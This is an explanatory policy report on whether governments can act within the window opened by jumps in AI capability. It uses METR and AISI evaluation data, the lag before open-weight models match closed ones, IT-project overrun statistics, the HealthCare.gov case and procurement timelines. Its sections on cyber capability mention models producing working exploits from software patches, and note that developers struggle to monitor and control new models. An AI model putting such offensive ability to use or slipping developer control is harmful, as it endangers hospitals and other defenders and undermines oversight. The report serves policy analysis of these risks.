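# Can governments act in time when AI capabilities jump?

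## When does a government's response to an AI advance come in time?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now gain important abilities within months, and a single release can change a risk within weeks. Governments usually take years to build a new computer system, make a large purchase or pass a law, although some have acted within days in a crisis. So far there are few AI cases that show whether governments can act in time when capabilities jump. Most of the evidence is older and comes from records of public IT and procurement programmes, the history of crisis response, and exercises in which officials rehearse an invented emergency. The events of 2026 offer a first check on predictions based on that evidence.

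A *capability shock* is a gain in what AI systems can do that is large and quick enough to make existing plans, rules or defences inadequate. Whether a gain counts therefore depends on the defences as well as the model. A gain that leaves a hospital exposed may barely affect a bank that repairs its software every week. A likely example of a shock dates from April 2026, when two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had observed since it began testing. AISI, a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date), reported this in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

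*Institutional capacity* means the people, authority, money, information and working systems that let a government carry out its decisions. The *response window* is the time between the first usable sign of a new capability and the point when acting can no longer prevent the harm. The window opens when the sign appears, even if nobody in government has seen it.

### Six steps against a deadline

A government responds to an AI advance in six steps: it notices the advance, understands it, decides what to do, authorises the action, obtains the means and carries the action out. Suppose a new AI model can find and exploit flaws in the software a country's hospitals use to keep patient records. The first usable sign of this ability is a published test result. The durations below are invented.

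| Step | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An official reads the test result and alerts the health ministry | 7 |
| Understand | Engineers confirm that the hospitals' software has flaws of this kind | 14 |
| Decide | The minister chooses to have every hospital checked and repaired | 7 |
| Authorise | Lawyers settle whether the ministry may scan hospital networks; the treasury releases money | 21 |
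| Obtain the means | The ministry signs a contract for scanning tools and hires engineers | 60 |
| Carry out | The engineers work through the hospitals | 40 |

A response is in time if the delays of all six steps add up to less than the response window. Here they add up to 149 days. If criminals can get an equally capable model after 120 days, the ministry is 29 days late. The longest delay is the *lead time*, the 60 days between deciding to obtain something and having it in use.

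When steps overlap, adding up their durations overstates the delay. The total delay is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. If the ministry starts buying while the lawyers are still at work, it saves 21 days and finishes on day 128. If the hospitals' own staff also begin repairs 20 days before the hired engineers arrive, the work ends on day 108, inside the window. But one blocked step can stop the whole response. If the law gives the ministry no power over private hospitals' networks, the fourth step has no end date for those hospitals, and finishing the other five sooner doesn't help them.

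The test counts any late response as a failure, even though harm rarely arrives all at once and a hospital that gets its repairs on day 130 is still better off than one that never gets them. It also measures only speed, so a ministry that repairs the wrong software by day 50 passes, and the quality of a response has to be judged separately. A government can also improve its chances of passing by lengthening the window instead of shortening the delays, for instance by persuading a developer to hold back a release.

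### How fast the models change

In its report on the automation of AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, leaves open how long policymakers have to make decisions if progress stays exponential. Estimates usually start from the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

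METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works. When a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a two-hour task, it usually needs much less than two hours.

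The measured speed of growth depends on the start date. After enlarging its task set in January, METR (2026) found that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's data since late 2024 at an 80% success rate, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's reporting, also gives four months. About four months is therefore a fair working figure for 2026, though METR's own figures fall on either side of it.

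AISI has its own series of estimates for attacks on computer systems. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, so a schedule based on the November figure would have been out of date within three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that applied METR's method with ten professional security experts, found somewhat slower rates, with a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

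Another measure of the pace is how long a model stays the best. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for as long, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median time at the top at about seven weeks, with 17 changes of lead since February 2024.

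Seven weeks is short even compared with the time needed to measure a model's capabilities. A single time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR often publishes the result much later and skips some models; its tracker listed no value for GPT-5.5. Capabilities can also jump without a scheduled release. After its first round of tests on Mythos Preview, AISI received a later version that completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack range no model had completed before. A government that relies on published evaluations to notice a jump has already lost some of the time it had to respond.

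Sources differ on whether AI progress is speeding up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and concluded that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). IFP points out that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The findings may both be right, because METR's covers only Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, while Epoch AI's covers the field.

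### What the measures leave out

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its tracker's current task set because, according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Of the 31 tasks that METR rated at eight hours or more in January, just five had measured human times; the others rest on estimates. Shorter horizons are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January figures, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. A correction that METR (2026) described in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's November 2026 update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

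The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, carrying through the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. Stronger human testers may also have taken the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time as well. The results are still mildly encouraging for the timing test, because comparing waits depends more on the rate than on the level.

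A more serious gap is that METR's tasks are mostly software work that a newcomer could do without background knowledge and that a program can mark. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. Models are also weaker where success takes judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reads data from inside OpenAI and Google as showing that the horizon for real work is far shorter than the benchmark figures. He argues that at OpenAI it also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

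If Naam is right, the four-month figure is a poor guide to when AI will transform an office. It may still be a decent guide to self-contained technical tasks that a computer can check, which include much of hacking. AISI separately cautions that its cyber results do not show how well these abilities would work against defended, real-world systems.

### One window that can be estimated

The timing test requires a deadline, and a doubling time only measures speed. One of the few measured deadlines comes from *open-weight models*, whose parameters are published, so anyone with the hardware can run them and nobody can recall them. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but those options are gone once an open-weight model matches its capabilities. Defenders can therefore use the lag between the closed model and its open-weight equal to prepare, and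 AISI treats the lag this way.

In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its overall index. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, only on cyber tasks and found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Other testers give longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's counterpart to AISI, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across five fields. The model appeared only about two months behind on benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, whereas CAISI fixed its suite in advance and included tests that were not public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's overall ability to that of a model released about six months earlier, but its cyber ability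 to that of one released only about four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October, that puts the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber.

The measured window is about four to eight months, depending on the model, the field and the test. Epoch AI concedes that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make some models look stronger than they are, so its four-month estimate may be too short. A health ministry deciding when hospitals must be ready would still be wise to plan on four months. AISI does not extend its cyber results to other capabilities, so a ministry worried about biological weapons cannot rely on them. AISI also declines to predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jump of April 2026 on the same schedule.

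Governments can also have less time than the open-weight lag. That lag is the right deadline only while the closed model stays under control, and IFP cites recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that developers already have trouble monitoring and controlling new models. The time is even shorter for a single software flaw. Programmers often publish corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the correction to the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had done this with the Firefox browser, producing working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. No ministry can complete a purchase in that interval, so protections for users have to be in place beforehand.

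### What a delay costs

If the horizon doubles every *D*, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) during a wait of length *t*. Three examples of waits from government practice are the 18 days for which Washington restricted two AI models in June 2026, a 99-day wait for access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the 35 months that a government IT project takes on average.

| Doubling time | 18 days | 99 days | 35 months |
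|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 1.15-fold | 2.2-fold | about 4,000-fold |
| Four months | 1.1-fold | 1.75-fold | about 430-fold |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 1.07-fold | 1.4-fold | about 43-fold |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. A horizon of 16 hours that grew 430-fold would reach nearly 6,900 hours, or about 41 months of human work. The METR author quoted above calls speculation about horizons of months or years fraught, because people do most work of that length with others, while the tasks in the suite are self-contained. Equal multiples can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

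The exact values in the last column mean very little because they depend so heavily on the doubling time, with a hundredfold spread between the top row and the bottom. The contrast between the columns holds in every row. Over 18 days, capabilities barely change. Over 99 days, they change enough that an official who gets access to a model may be studying one that is no longer the best. If models stay in the lead for a median of seven weeks, the lead would change about twice in that time. Over 35 months, even the longest doubling time leaves a project team with a specification written for a different technology.

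Real progress is less steady than the formula implies, because new abilities arrive with particular models. If a release like Mythos Preview falls within an 18-day delay, the loss is far more than a tenth.

### Capability and effect

Most economic effects of this growth come only after people adopt the technology, and adoption is slow for reasons that the time horizon does not measure. The METR author notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Employers also have to redesign work around the tool and find people to check the output. A finance ministry concerned about jobs may therefore have considerably longer than four months to respond, even after a large jump.

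Attackers don't have to wait for any of that. They can use a tool that fails half the time, because a failed attempt often costs little and another target will do just as well. According to AISI, one long run on its simulated networks cost roughly $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Defenders are in the same position as the employer. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

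A model that completes AISI's simulated networks might still fail against a well-run bank, because the simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Even so, one release can open several response windows of very different lengths, and a government that is early for one may be late for another.

### Five kinds of act

"Government response" covers five very different kinds of action. A government can convene people, for example by meeting with hospital directors and software makers to share what it knows and ask for help. It can order somebody to act under a power it already holds, such as by telling hospitals to disconnect a vulnerable system. It can obtain a resource that already exists, such as a scanning tool, an expert or access to a restricted model. It can build something that does not exist yet, such as a national service that repairs hospital software.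 And it can legislate to create a power or duty that current law lacks.

Different kinds of government response are likely to be delayed at different steps. Convening a meeting requires hardly any authority and no purchases, so most of the delay comes from noticing and understanding the advance. An order is quick if the government's legal power is clear, but otherwise stalls at authorisation. Obtaining goods or staff depends on sellers, candidates and procurement rules. Building something new involves the same delays, plus the difficulty of making it work. Legislation has to wait for a majority.

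Proposals for better preparation usually mix measures that require different kinds of action. IFP's 23 recommendations include giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, which requires a vote in Congress, and setting clear roles for the agencies, which requires an instruction from the White House. IFP also wants CAISI to co-lead a consortium with industry, which would start with invitations and, if it succeeds, produce working technology.

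Most real responses require several kinds of action in sequence, so claims that a government acted quickly can mislead. The health minister may convene a meeting on day 2 and order repairs on day 3, and the newspapers will call that fast. But if the hospitals have no engineers to do the work, they must hire them first. The response comes in time only if the last hospital's software is safe before the window closes.

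## What do the records of government IT projects show?

Building a new computer system is the best-documented way for a government to respond to an AI advance. Researchers have compared planned and actual costs for thousands of finished IT projects, and planned and actual dates for some of them. Before a department starts work on a new system, it can use these comparisons to estimate how late the system will be.

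### Forecasting from finished projects

A project team can estimate its finishing date by listing the tasks and adding up how long each should take, but this leaves out problems nobody has thought of yet. *Reference-class forecasting* starts instead from what happened to other projects. The forecaster chooses a *reference class*, a set of completed projects similar enough to the new one to predict from. She then works out how far each departed from its plan, ranks the results from best to worst, and judges where the new project will fall among them. Her best single guess is the middle result, unless she has good evidence that the project will do better or worse than usual.

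Suppose ten earlier projects took 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 4.0 times as long as planned (the numbers are invented). The median is 1.25, so a project planned for 12 months will probably take about 15. A minister who wants to be 90% sure of the date should allow 24 months, because nine of the ten projects took no more than twice their planned time. If the new project overruns by as much as the tenth, it will take four years.

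*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) traces this "outside view" to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Choosing the class of past projects is hard because a narrow class resembles the new project closely but contains few cases, while a broad one contains many that may be irrelevant. The threat from advanced AI may have no precedent, but somebody responding to it still has to specify a system, build it, test it and connect it to old databases, as in past projects. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also found that projects whose own staff described them as unique were three times as likely to go badly over budget.

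### 1,355 public projects

Budzier and Flyvbjerg assembled data on 1,355 public-sector IT projects, with support from the consultancy McKinsey. They sent freedom of information requests to 26 US federal departments, collected project documents from public bodies, and used reports by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and by its counterparts abroad. On average, the projects lasted 35 months and had a budget of $130 million.

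The typical project stayed on budget and took 24% longer than planned, but 18% of projects went more than 25% over budget. If costs followed a bell curve, more than 99% of projects would end up between 30% below budget and 25% above it. The distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than a bell curve implies.

| Group | Share of projects | Median cost against budget | Median delay |
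|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers (more than 25% over budget) | 18% | +130% | +41% |
| All projects over budget | 28% | +47% | +38% |
| "Normal" projects | 31% | 0% | +24% |
| "Starved" projects (budget cut) | 51% | −75% | not given |

The shares add up to 128%, so the groups overlap. Every outlier is also over budget, but even without the outliers the shares add up to 110%. The 24% delay applies only to the "normal" group, and the largest group has no delay figure, so it is safest to read 24% as the delay of a project that keeps to its budget. The abstract and the table also differ slightly on the share of outliers among standard software projects, with 24% in the abstract and 26% in the table.

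Either figure is higher than the 18% of bespoke software projects that became outliers, so a ministry that buys a standard product to save time may be taking a greater risk. Data-management projects did worst, at 41%, and a system for pooling reports of AI incidents might well be one of those. Half of all projects lost most of their money, but that share may not be normal, because Budzier and Flyvbjerg counted budget cuts over the previous four years, which included the aftermath of the financial crisis.

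They also found that each extra year a project ran added 4.2 percentage points to its average cost risk. They recommend dividing projects into modules, which seems to suit a government that needs to act quickly.

### The tail

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) analysed 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from 104 US government agencies and the rest from 872 firms. Both estimated and actual costs were available for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates (2.1 times in the public sector) because a small number had enormous overruns. The worst overrun relative to its budget was on a minor workflow customisation, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

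Large overruns in this sample follow a *power law*. Let *x* be a project's actual cost divided by its estimated cost. Above some threshold *x*₀, the probability density is

*f*(*x*) = ((α − 1)/*x*₀) · (*x*/*x*₀)^(−α)

and the chance that a project already past *x*₀ also exceeds *x* is (*x*/*x*₀)^(−(α − 1)). The exponent α determines how fat the tail is, with a lower value meaning a fatter tail. The best fit had a threshold of 2 and an exponent of 2.3. Each doubling of *x* therefore divides the number of projects by 2^1.3, or about 2.5. Of the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the formula puts about 200 above four times and 60 above ten times. Under a bell curve the numbers would fall much faster, because each further step would be rarer by a growing factor.

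A power law has a finite mean only if its exponent, α, is greater than 2, and a finite variance only if α is greater than 3. At 2.3 the mean exists but the variance does not, so a standard deviation is a poor guide to the risk. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues raised the threshold to any value between 7.1 and 18.8, α fell below 2. They conclude that the average overrun of IT projects doesn't exist, in the sense that the average of a sample would keep growing as the sample grew.

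That conclusion seems too strong, because whether a mean exists depends on the end of the tail, and the exponent was below 2 only in the middle of it. Budgets are also finite, and somebody usually cancels a project long before its cost becomes extreme. Still, a department that has finished fifty projects has probably not yet seen how badly one can go.

Delays matter more than costs for a response to AI, and the distribution of delays has a thinner tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues used the planned and actual schedules of 962 projects to estimate a tail exponent of 3.3 above a threshold of 1.08, which implies a finite mean and variance.

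The researchers suspect that interdependent components cause the extreme overruns, because a fault in one part forces changes in every part connected to it. To test this, they simulated a system of 300 components. About half had no connections, most of the others had one to five, one had 25 and one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one component went over budget and passed the same overrun along its connections. The totals were compatible with a power law, but only just (p = 0.07, where a value below 0.05 would have ruled it out). The simulated tail began at nearly 29 times the budget, whereas the tail in the real data begins at twice the budget. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism on real projects, so it remains a plausible guess.

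In the later study, overruns did not differ significantly between short, medium and long projects (p = 0.933). That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 4.2 points a year, although the samples differ and the projects in the later one were much smaller. Faster delivery is a good reason to keep a project short, but the evidence that shorter projects also carry less cost risk is mixed.

### An older and worse statistic

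For years the most familiar figures on IT failure came from the Standish Group, a consultancy whose 1994 CHAOS report put the average cost overrun of software projects at 189%. Researchers and government advisers repeated this figure so often that Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold (2006) checked it against other surveys in *How large are software cost overruns?*. *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 real projects and found that the results did not reflect how those projects had gone.

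One objection to Standish's definitions of success is that managing by them distorts the estimates. If success means staying within the first estimate, a manager can succeed by padding it. Standish then averaged many organisations' estimates without knowing which way each was biased.

Public projects in the 2022 sample cost on average more than double their estimates, so a high average can be real. But the median project in that sample was on budget, so treating the 189% figure as typical would be badly wrong for most projects.

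### A 24-month system

Suppose a department plans to build a system that monitors public networks for AI-run attacks and to have it working in 24 months. Budzier and Flyvbjerg's figures give the following forecasts.

| If the project turns out like | It is ready in month | It costs |
|---|---|---|
| the plan | 24 | the budget |
| a "normal" project | 30 | the budget |
| a typical project over budget | 33 | 1.5 times the budget |
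| a typical outlier | 34 | 2.3 times the budget |

These are medians, so about half the projects in each group did worse. The 2022 exponent gives a rough idea of how much worse. Once the project is more than 8% late, in about month 26, it has an even chance of running past month 35, roughly one chance in four of running past month 48, and one in ten of running past month 72. Flyvbjerg and colleagues do not report how many projects ran more than 8% late, so the department can't use these figures to calculate its odds at the start.

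The normal delay of six months is longer than the shortest estimate of the time before an open-weight model matches a closed one, which is four months. But the length of the plan is a bigger problem than the delay, because a window of four to eight months closes more than a year before the system is due. To be ready within eight months despite a 24% delay, the department would need a plan of about six and a half months. To be ready within four months, it would need a plan of little more than three.

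The 30-month system may still help against later models if its specification doesn't depend on what today's models can do. *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business reports that Flyvbjerg advises planning large projects slowly, building them fast and using small repeatable pieces. A department that starts this slow planning after a capability shock will use up the time it has to respond, so it would have to plan beforehand.

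The forecast also assumes that the project will be completed, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out cancelled projects, whose outcomes organisations rarely record. Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe a cancelled British project, using the National Audit Office's account. In 1996 the Benefits Agency and the Post Office agreed a £1 billion contract to change how 17 million people received their benefits. Within the year they had extended the development time from seven months to twelve. They abandoned the project in May 1999, with the software unfinished and completion forecast to be three years late.

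The 2022 sample may also make the record of IT projects look better than it is. Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached 367 firms, and the 29 that shared data all kept formal records, which careless organisations are less likely to do.

### HealthCare.gov

A distribution gives the odds for a class of projects, but it doesn't show whether a particular agency is bound to fail. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, is a useful case because the same agency was in charge during both the failure and the recovery. To find out what happened, the inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG (2017), interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors and read thousands of documents.

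President Obama signed the Affordable Care Act on 23 March 2010. On 1 July, 100 days later, a first version of the website with a simple screening tool opened successfully, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Lessons Learned Over a Decade with Health Care Marketplace*. The full marketplace was far more complicated because it had to create accounts, check applicants' details against federal records, work out who was eligible for help, and send enrolments to insurers. HHS OIG found that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, divided the work into 60 contracts with 33 companies.

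The marketplace opened on 1 October 2013 and began to fail within two hours. About 250,000 people were using it at once, five times as many as CMS had expected. Six of them managed to apply and choose a plan that day.

High traffic caused only part of the trouble. HHS OIG considers the lack of a clear leader the most serious cause. CMS also spent too long on policy and was still changing the requirements well into 2013, which left contractors little time to build. Nobody had the job of making the parts work together. The company that built the account system later said it hadn't known that every visitor would have to go through that system. The main software sometimes queried a database more than 100 times for an operation that needed one or two queries. CMS never tested the whole system from end to end.

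There had been many warnings. Independent reviewers found many coding defects in February, and in July an early and fairly simple component had 105 defects a week after it was due. Managers cut functions and, two months before the launch, raised the number of CMS staff on the project from 51 to 111. The leadership never formally discussed postponing the launch. Some staff believed that the law required the website to open on 1 October, but it required insurance coverage to begin by 1 January 2014.

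The repair took about two months. On 22 October the health department announced a new leader, and at around the same time the US chief technology officer recruited a small group of engineers and managers from technology firms. They worked with CMS staff and the original contractors, and project leaders assigned tasks by skill, regardless of employer. CMS corrected the existing code instead of starting again, and appointed one contractor to coordinate the others. Until CMS bought monitoring tools, the team often learned from CNN that the site was down. CMS also postponed a planned marketplace for small businesses by a year.

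CMS's *HealthCare.gov Progress and Performance Report* (2013) says the team had made more than 400 fixes by the end of November. The site was working 42.9% of the time at the start of that month and 95.1% at the end, and its error rate fell from over 6% to under 1%. These figures come from an agency under great pressure to announce a success, and some of its claims were generous. CMS said the site could handle 50,000 simultaneous users, but HHS OIG says only that it could handle more than 35,000 without crashing. The "vast majority" of users for whom the site worked was about 80%, up from 30% five weeks earlier, according to the Benton Institute's *Healthcare.gov now works for 80 percent of users after 400 fixes*. In *HealthCare.gov Headaches Continue* (2013), the Senate Republican Policy Committee objected, with some justice, that the site still failed for one user in five.

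Enrolment is more convincing evidence of the recovery. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan by 28 December and 5.4 million by the end of the first enrolment period. Much still didn't work in February 2014, when the system could not resolve 2.6 million of 2.9 million mismatches between applications and government records. The estimated value of six key contracts had risen from $464 million to $824 million. The main software contract rose the most, from $58 million to $207 million. By Budzier and Flyvbjerg's definition that contract was an extreme outlier, although part of the increase paid for added work.

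CMS got new management in October, and results improved within weeks even though the agency, most of the contractors and the code were the same. This suggests that failure was not a fixed trait of CMS. One CMS official said that the agency had needed an organisational surge more than a technological one. Better hardware also helped, so new management doesn't explain all of the improvement, but the case is strong evidence against the idea that governments can't do this kind of work.

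The HealthCare.gov team spent those two months repairing the product of three and a half years' work, so the rescue doesn't show that a government can build such a system in that time. The team also had the President's attention because the failure was front-page news. Some staff worked 24-hour shifts and slept in nearby hotels, and HHS OIG describes exhaustion and high turnover afterwards. A government could rescue one project this way, but it would struggle to do so every few months, each time a new AI model made another system urgent.

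### What auditors find now

Problems with federal IT have continued since HealthCare.gov. GAO added federal IT acquisitions and operations to its list of high-risk areas in 2015, and they are still on it. GAO's *Mission-Critical Information Technology* (2025) examined 16 programmes with a combined expected cost of at least $50 billion and repeated that federal IT has often cost more than expected, taken longer and failed to perform. However, by January 2025 agencies had carried out about three quarters of the 1,881 recommendations GAO had made in this area since 2010, though 463 were still open.

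Old systems are changing slowly. In 2019 GAO identified the ten federal systems most in need of modernisation. Agencies had finished modernising three of them by the time of a follow-up audit that began in January 2024, FedScoop reported, and the other seven were between 23 and 59 years old. GAO warns that failed replacements would keep increasingly vulnerable systems in use for longer. Delays therefore also leave governments exposed for longer to AI models that are good at finding software flaws.

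Money alone has not produced quick results. Congress created a Technology Modernization Fund in 2017, and by June 2025 it had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects. According to GAO, 11 had saved a total of $13.5 million, and 24 were expected to save $1.06 billion eventually. Savings are an imperfect test because some projects were never meant to save money. HSToday's *DHS Acquisition Costs Rise by $11.4B as Programs Adapt to Changing Conditions* reports a 2026 GAO finding that DHS's current major acquisitions, not all of them IT, will cost over $11 billion more than first planned, out of a total of more than $55 billion.

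The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, has trouble with its own systems too. In fiscal year 2021 it paid for a five-year modernisation plan costing about $29 million, according to its inspector general. By May 2026 it had completed 39 of the plan's 61 initiatives, ExecutiveGov reported, and the inspector general found it hard to establish what they had cost. MeriTalk reports that GAO found unreliable cost and schedule estimates at the Census Bureau and the Small Business Administration. An agency that doesn't record what its projects cost and how long they took can't use them as a reference class when it forecasts new ones.

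Auditors choose large, critical or troubled systems, so their findings can't be used to estimate a failure rate for government IT as a whole. But they suggest that the problems didn't end with the projects of 2002 to 2014. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in the size of overruns during those 13 years. Their data are too old to show whether AI coding tools have since shortened government projects.

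### Late for the plan or late for the threat

An overrun measures lateness against a plan, whereas the timing test measures it against a threat, so a project can fail one and pass the other. HealthCare.gov opened on the planned day but took another two months to work properly. Even so, over a million people had chosen a plan by the time coverage had to begin. Conversely, a department could deliver a 24-month system exactly on schedule and still be sixteen months too late for an eight-month window. The overrun figures also exclude any months that officials spend noticing a new capability and working out what it means, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues took their estimates from the final investment decision.

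The averages can also be too pessimistic. They combine tax systems and payroll software with small emergency tools, and some governments have built new systems very quickly, as the UK did for its pandemic furlough payments. A department that can make do with a small tool should compare its project with other small tools.

A minister who orders a hospital to disconnect a vulnerable server needs the legal power to give that order and someone at the hospital who knows how to carry it out. These distributions are relevant only if the hospital can't treat patients without that server and has to wait for a replacement.

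## How long does a government take to buy a tool or hire an expert?

A government responding to an AI advance can often buy an existing tool or hire people who already understand the new model. Companies already sell tools that scan hospital networks for flaws, for example. Buying a tool avoids the risks of a development project, but an agency still has to find the money, choose a seller, sign a contract and check that the tool is safe to connect to its networks. In the United States this takes from a few weeks to more than two years, depending mostly on what the agency arranged beforehand.

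### From budget to contract

US agencies usually plan their spending more than a year before the fiscal year begins, so an unexpected purchase must come from money Congress has already granted. Stopgap funding makes this harder because it generally bars agencies from starting new programmes. The government ran on stopgap funding for all of fiscal year 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nondefense Contract Spending Fell in Fiscal 2025* (2025).

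The Pentagon also has to buy software with money that Congress divides into research, procurement and maintenance, although a software supplier does all three at once. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, says this mismatch routinely delays software purchases for months and sometimes ends them.

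Once it has the money, the agency defines what it needs, researches the market and gets the purchase approved. This may be the longest stage, and it is poorly measured. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told auditors that ordinary contracts can take two years to award and that approval alone can take up to a year, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

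Much better figures exist for *procurement administrative lead time*, the time from the solicitation, when the agency invites offers, to the signing of the contract. The White House's procurement policy office, OFPP (2021), made this a government-wide measure. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) gives the most detailed breakdown, covering about 235,000 Defense Department awards worth more than $250,000 each from fiscal years 2019 to 2022. The table below includes framework contracts, which set general terms under which agencies can place orders later.

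| Type of award | Median days from solicitation to award |
|---|---|
| Order on an existing framework contract | 21 |
| IT purchase of any type | 25 |
| New stand-alone contract | 97 |
| New framework contract | 179 |
| New stand-alone contract of $250 million or more | 322 |

The 21-day figure is misleading for anyone buying an AI tool. The Defense Logistics Agency placed almost a third of those orders, mostly for routine supplies, and it placed nearly 90% of them on the day of the solicitation. The median was 38 to 50 days in the Army, Navy and Air Force.

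These medians cover one department and stop in 2022. Data from other agencies may be less reliable. GAO found that most agencies' reports on the quality of their procurement data were missing or inadequate (Lyskawa, 2025, *GAO Says Agencies' Procurement Data Reports Are Lacking*).

A losing bidder can also challenge the award. GAO decided every such protest in fiscal year 2025 within 100 days, but a 100-day protest would double the time a typical new contract takes.

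The UK's Procurement Act 2023 sets minimum times for buying. Suppliers normally get at least 25 days to submit an electronic tender, or 10 if the purchase is urgent. After announcing the winner, the buyer usually has to wait eight working days before signing. An ordinary competition therefore takes at least five weeks, not counting the time officials need to read the bids. Orders under existing framework agreements avoid most of that wait.

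### Permission to switch it on

Most AI tools are cloud services, and US agencies generally need a security authorisation before they can put government data on one. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews these services so that agencies don't each have to review them from scratch. At the start of fiscal year 2025, final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025). A company new to the process could expect to spend two to three years on it, if an agency agreed to be its sponsor.

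By September 2025, FedRAMP's final review took less than 30 days. A month earlier, the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP and buys on behalf of other agencies, had announced that authorisations took about five weeks instead of over a year (GSA, 2025). That comparison overstates the gain for a company starting from scratch, because five weeks is the typical time for FedRAMP's own review (FedRAMP, 2025). Before that review starts, the company has to prepare its evidence and have an outside assessor check it.

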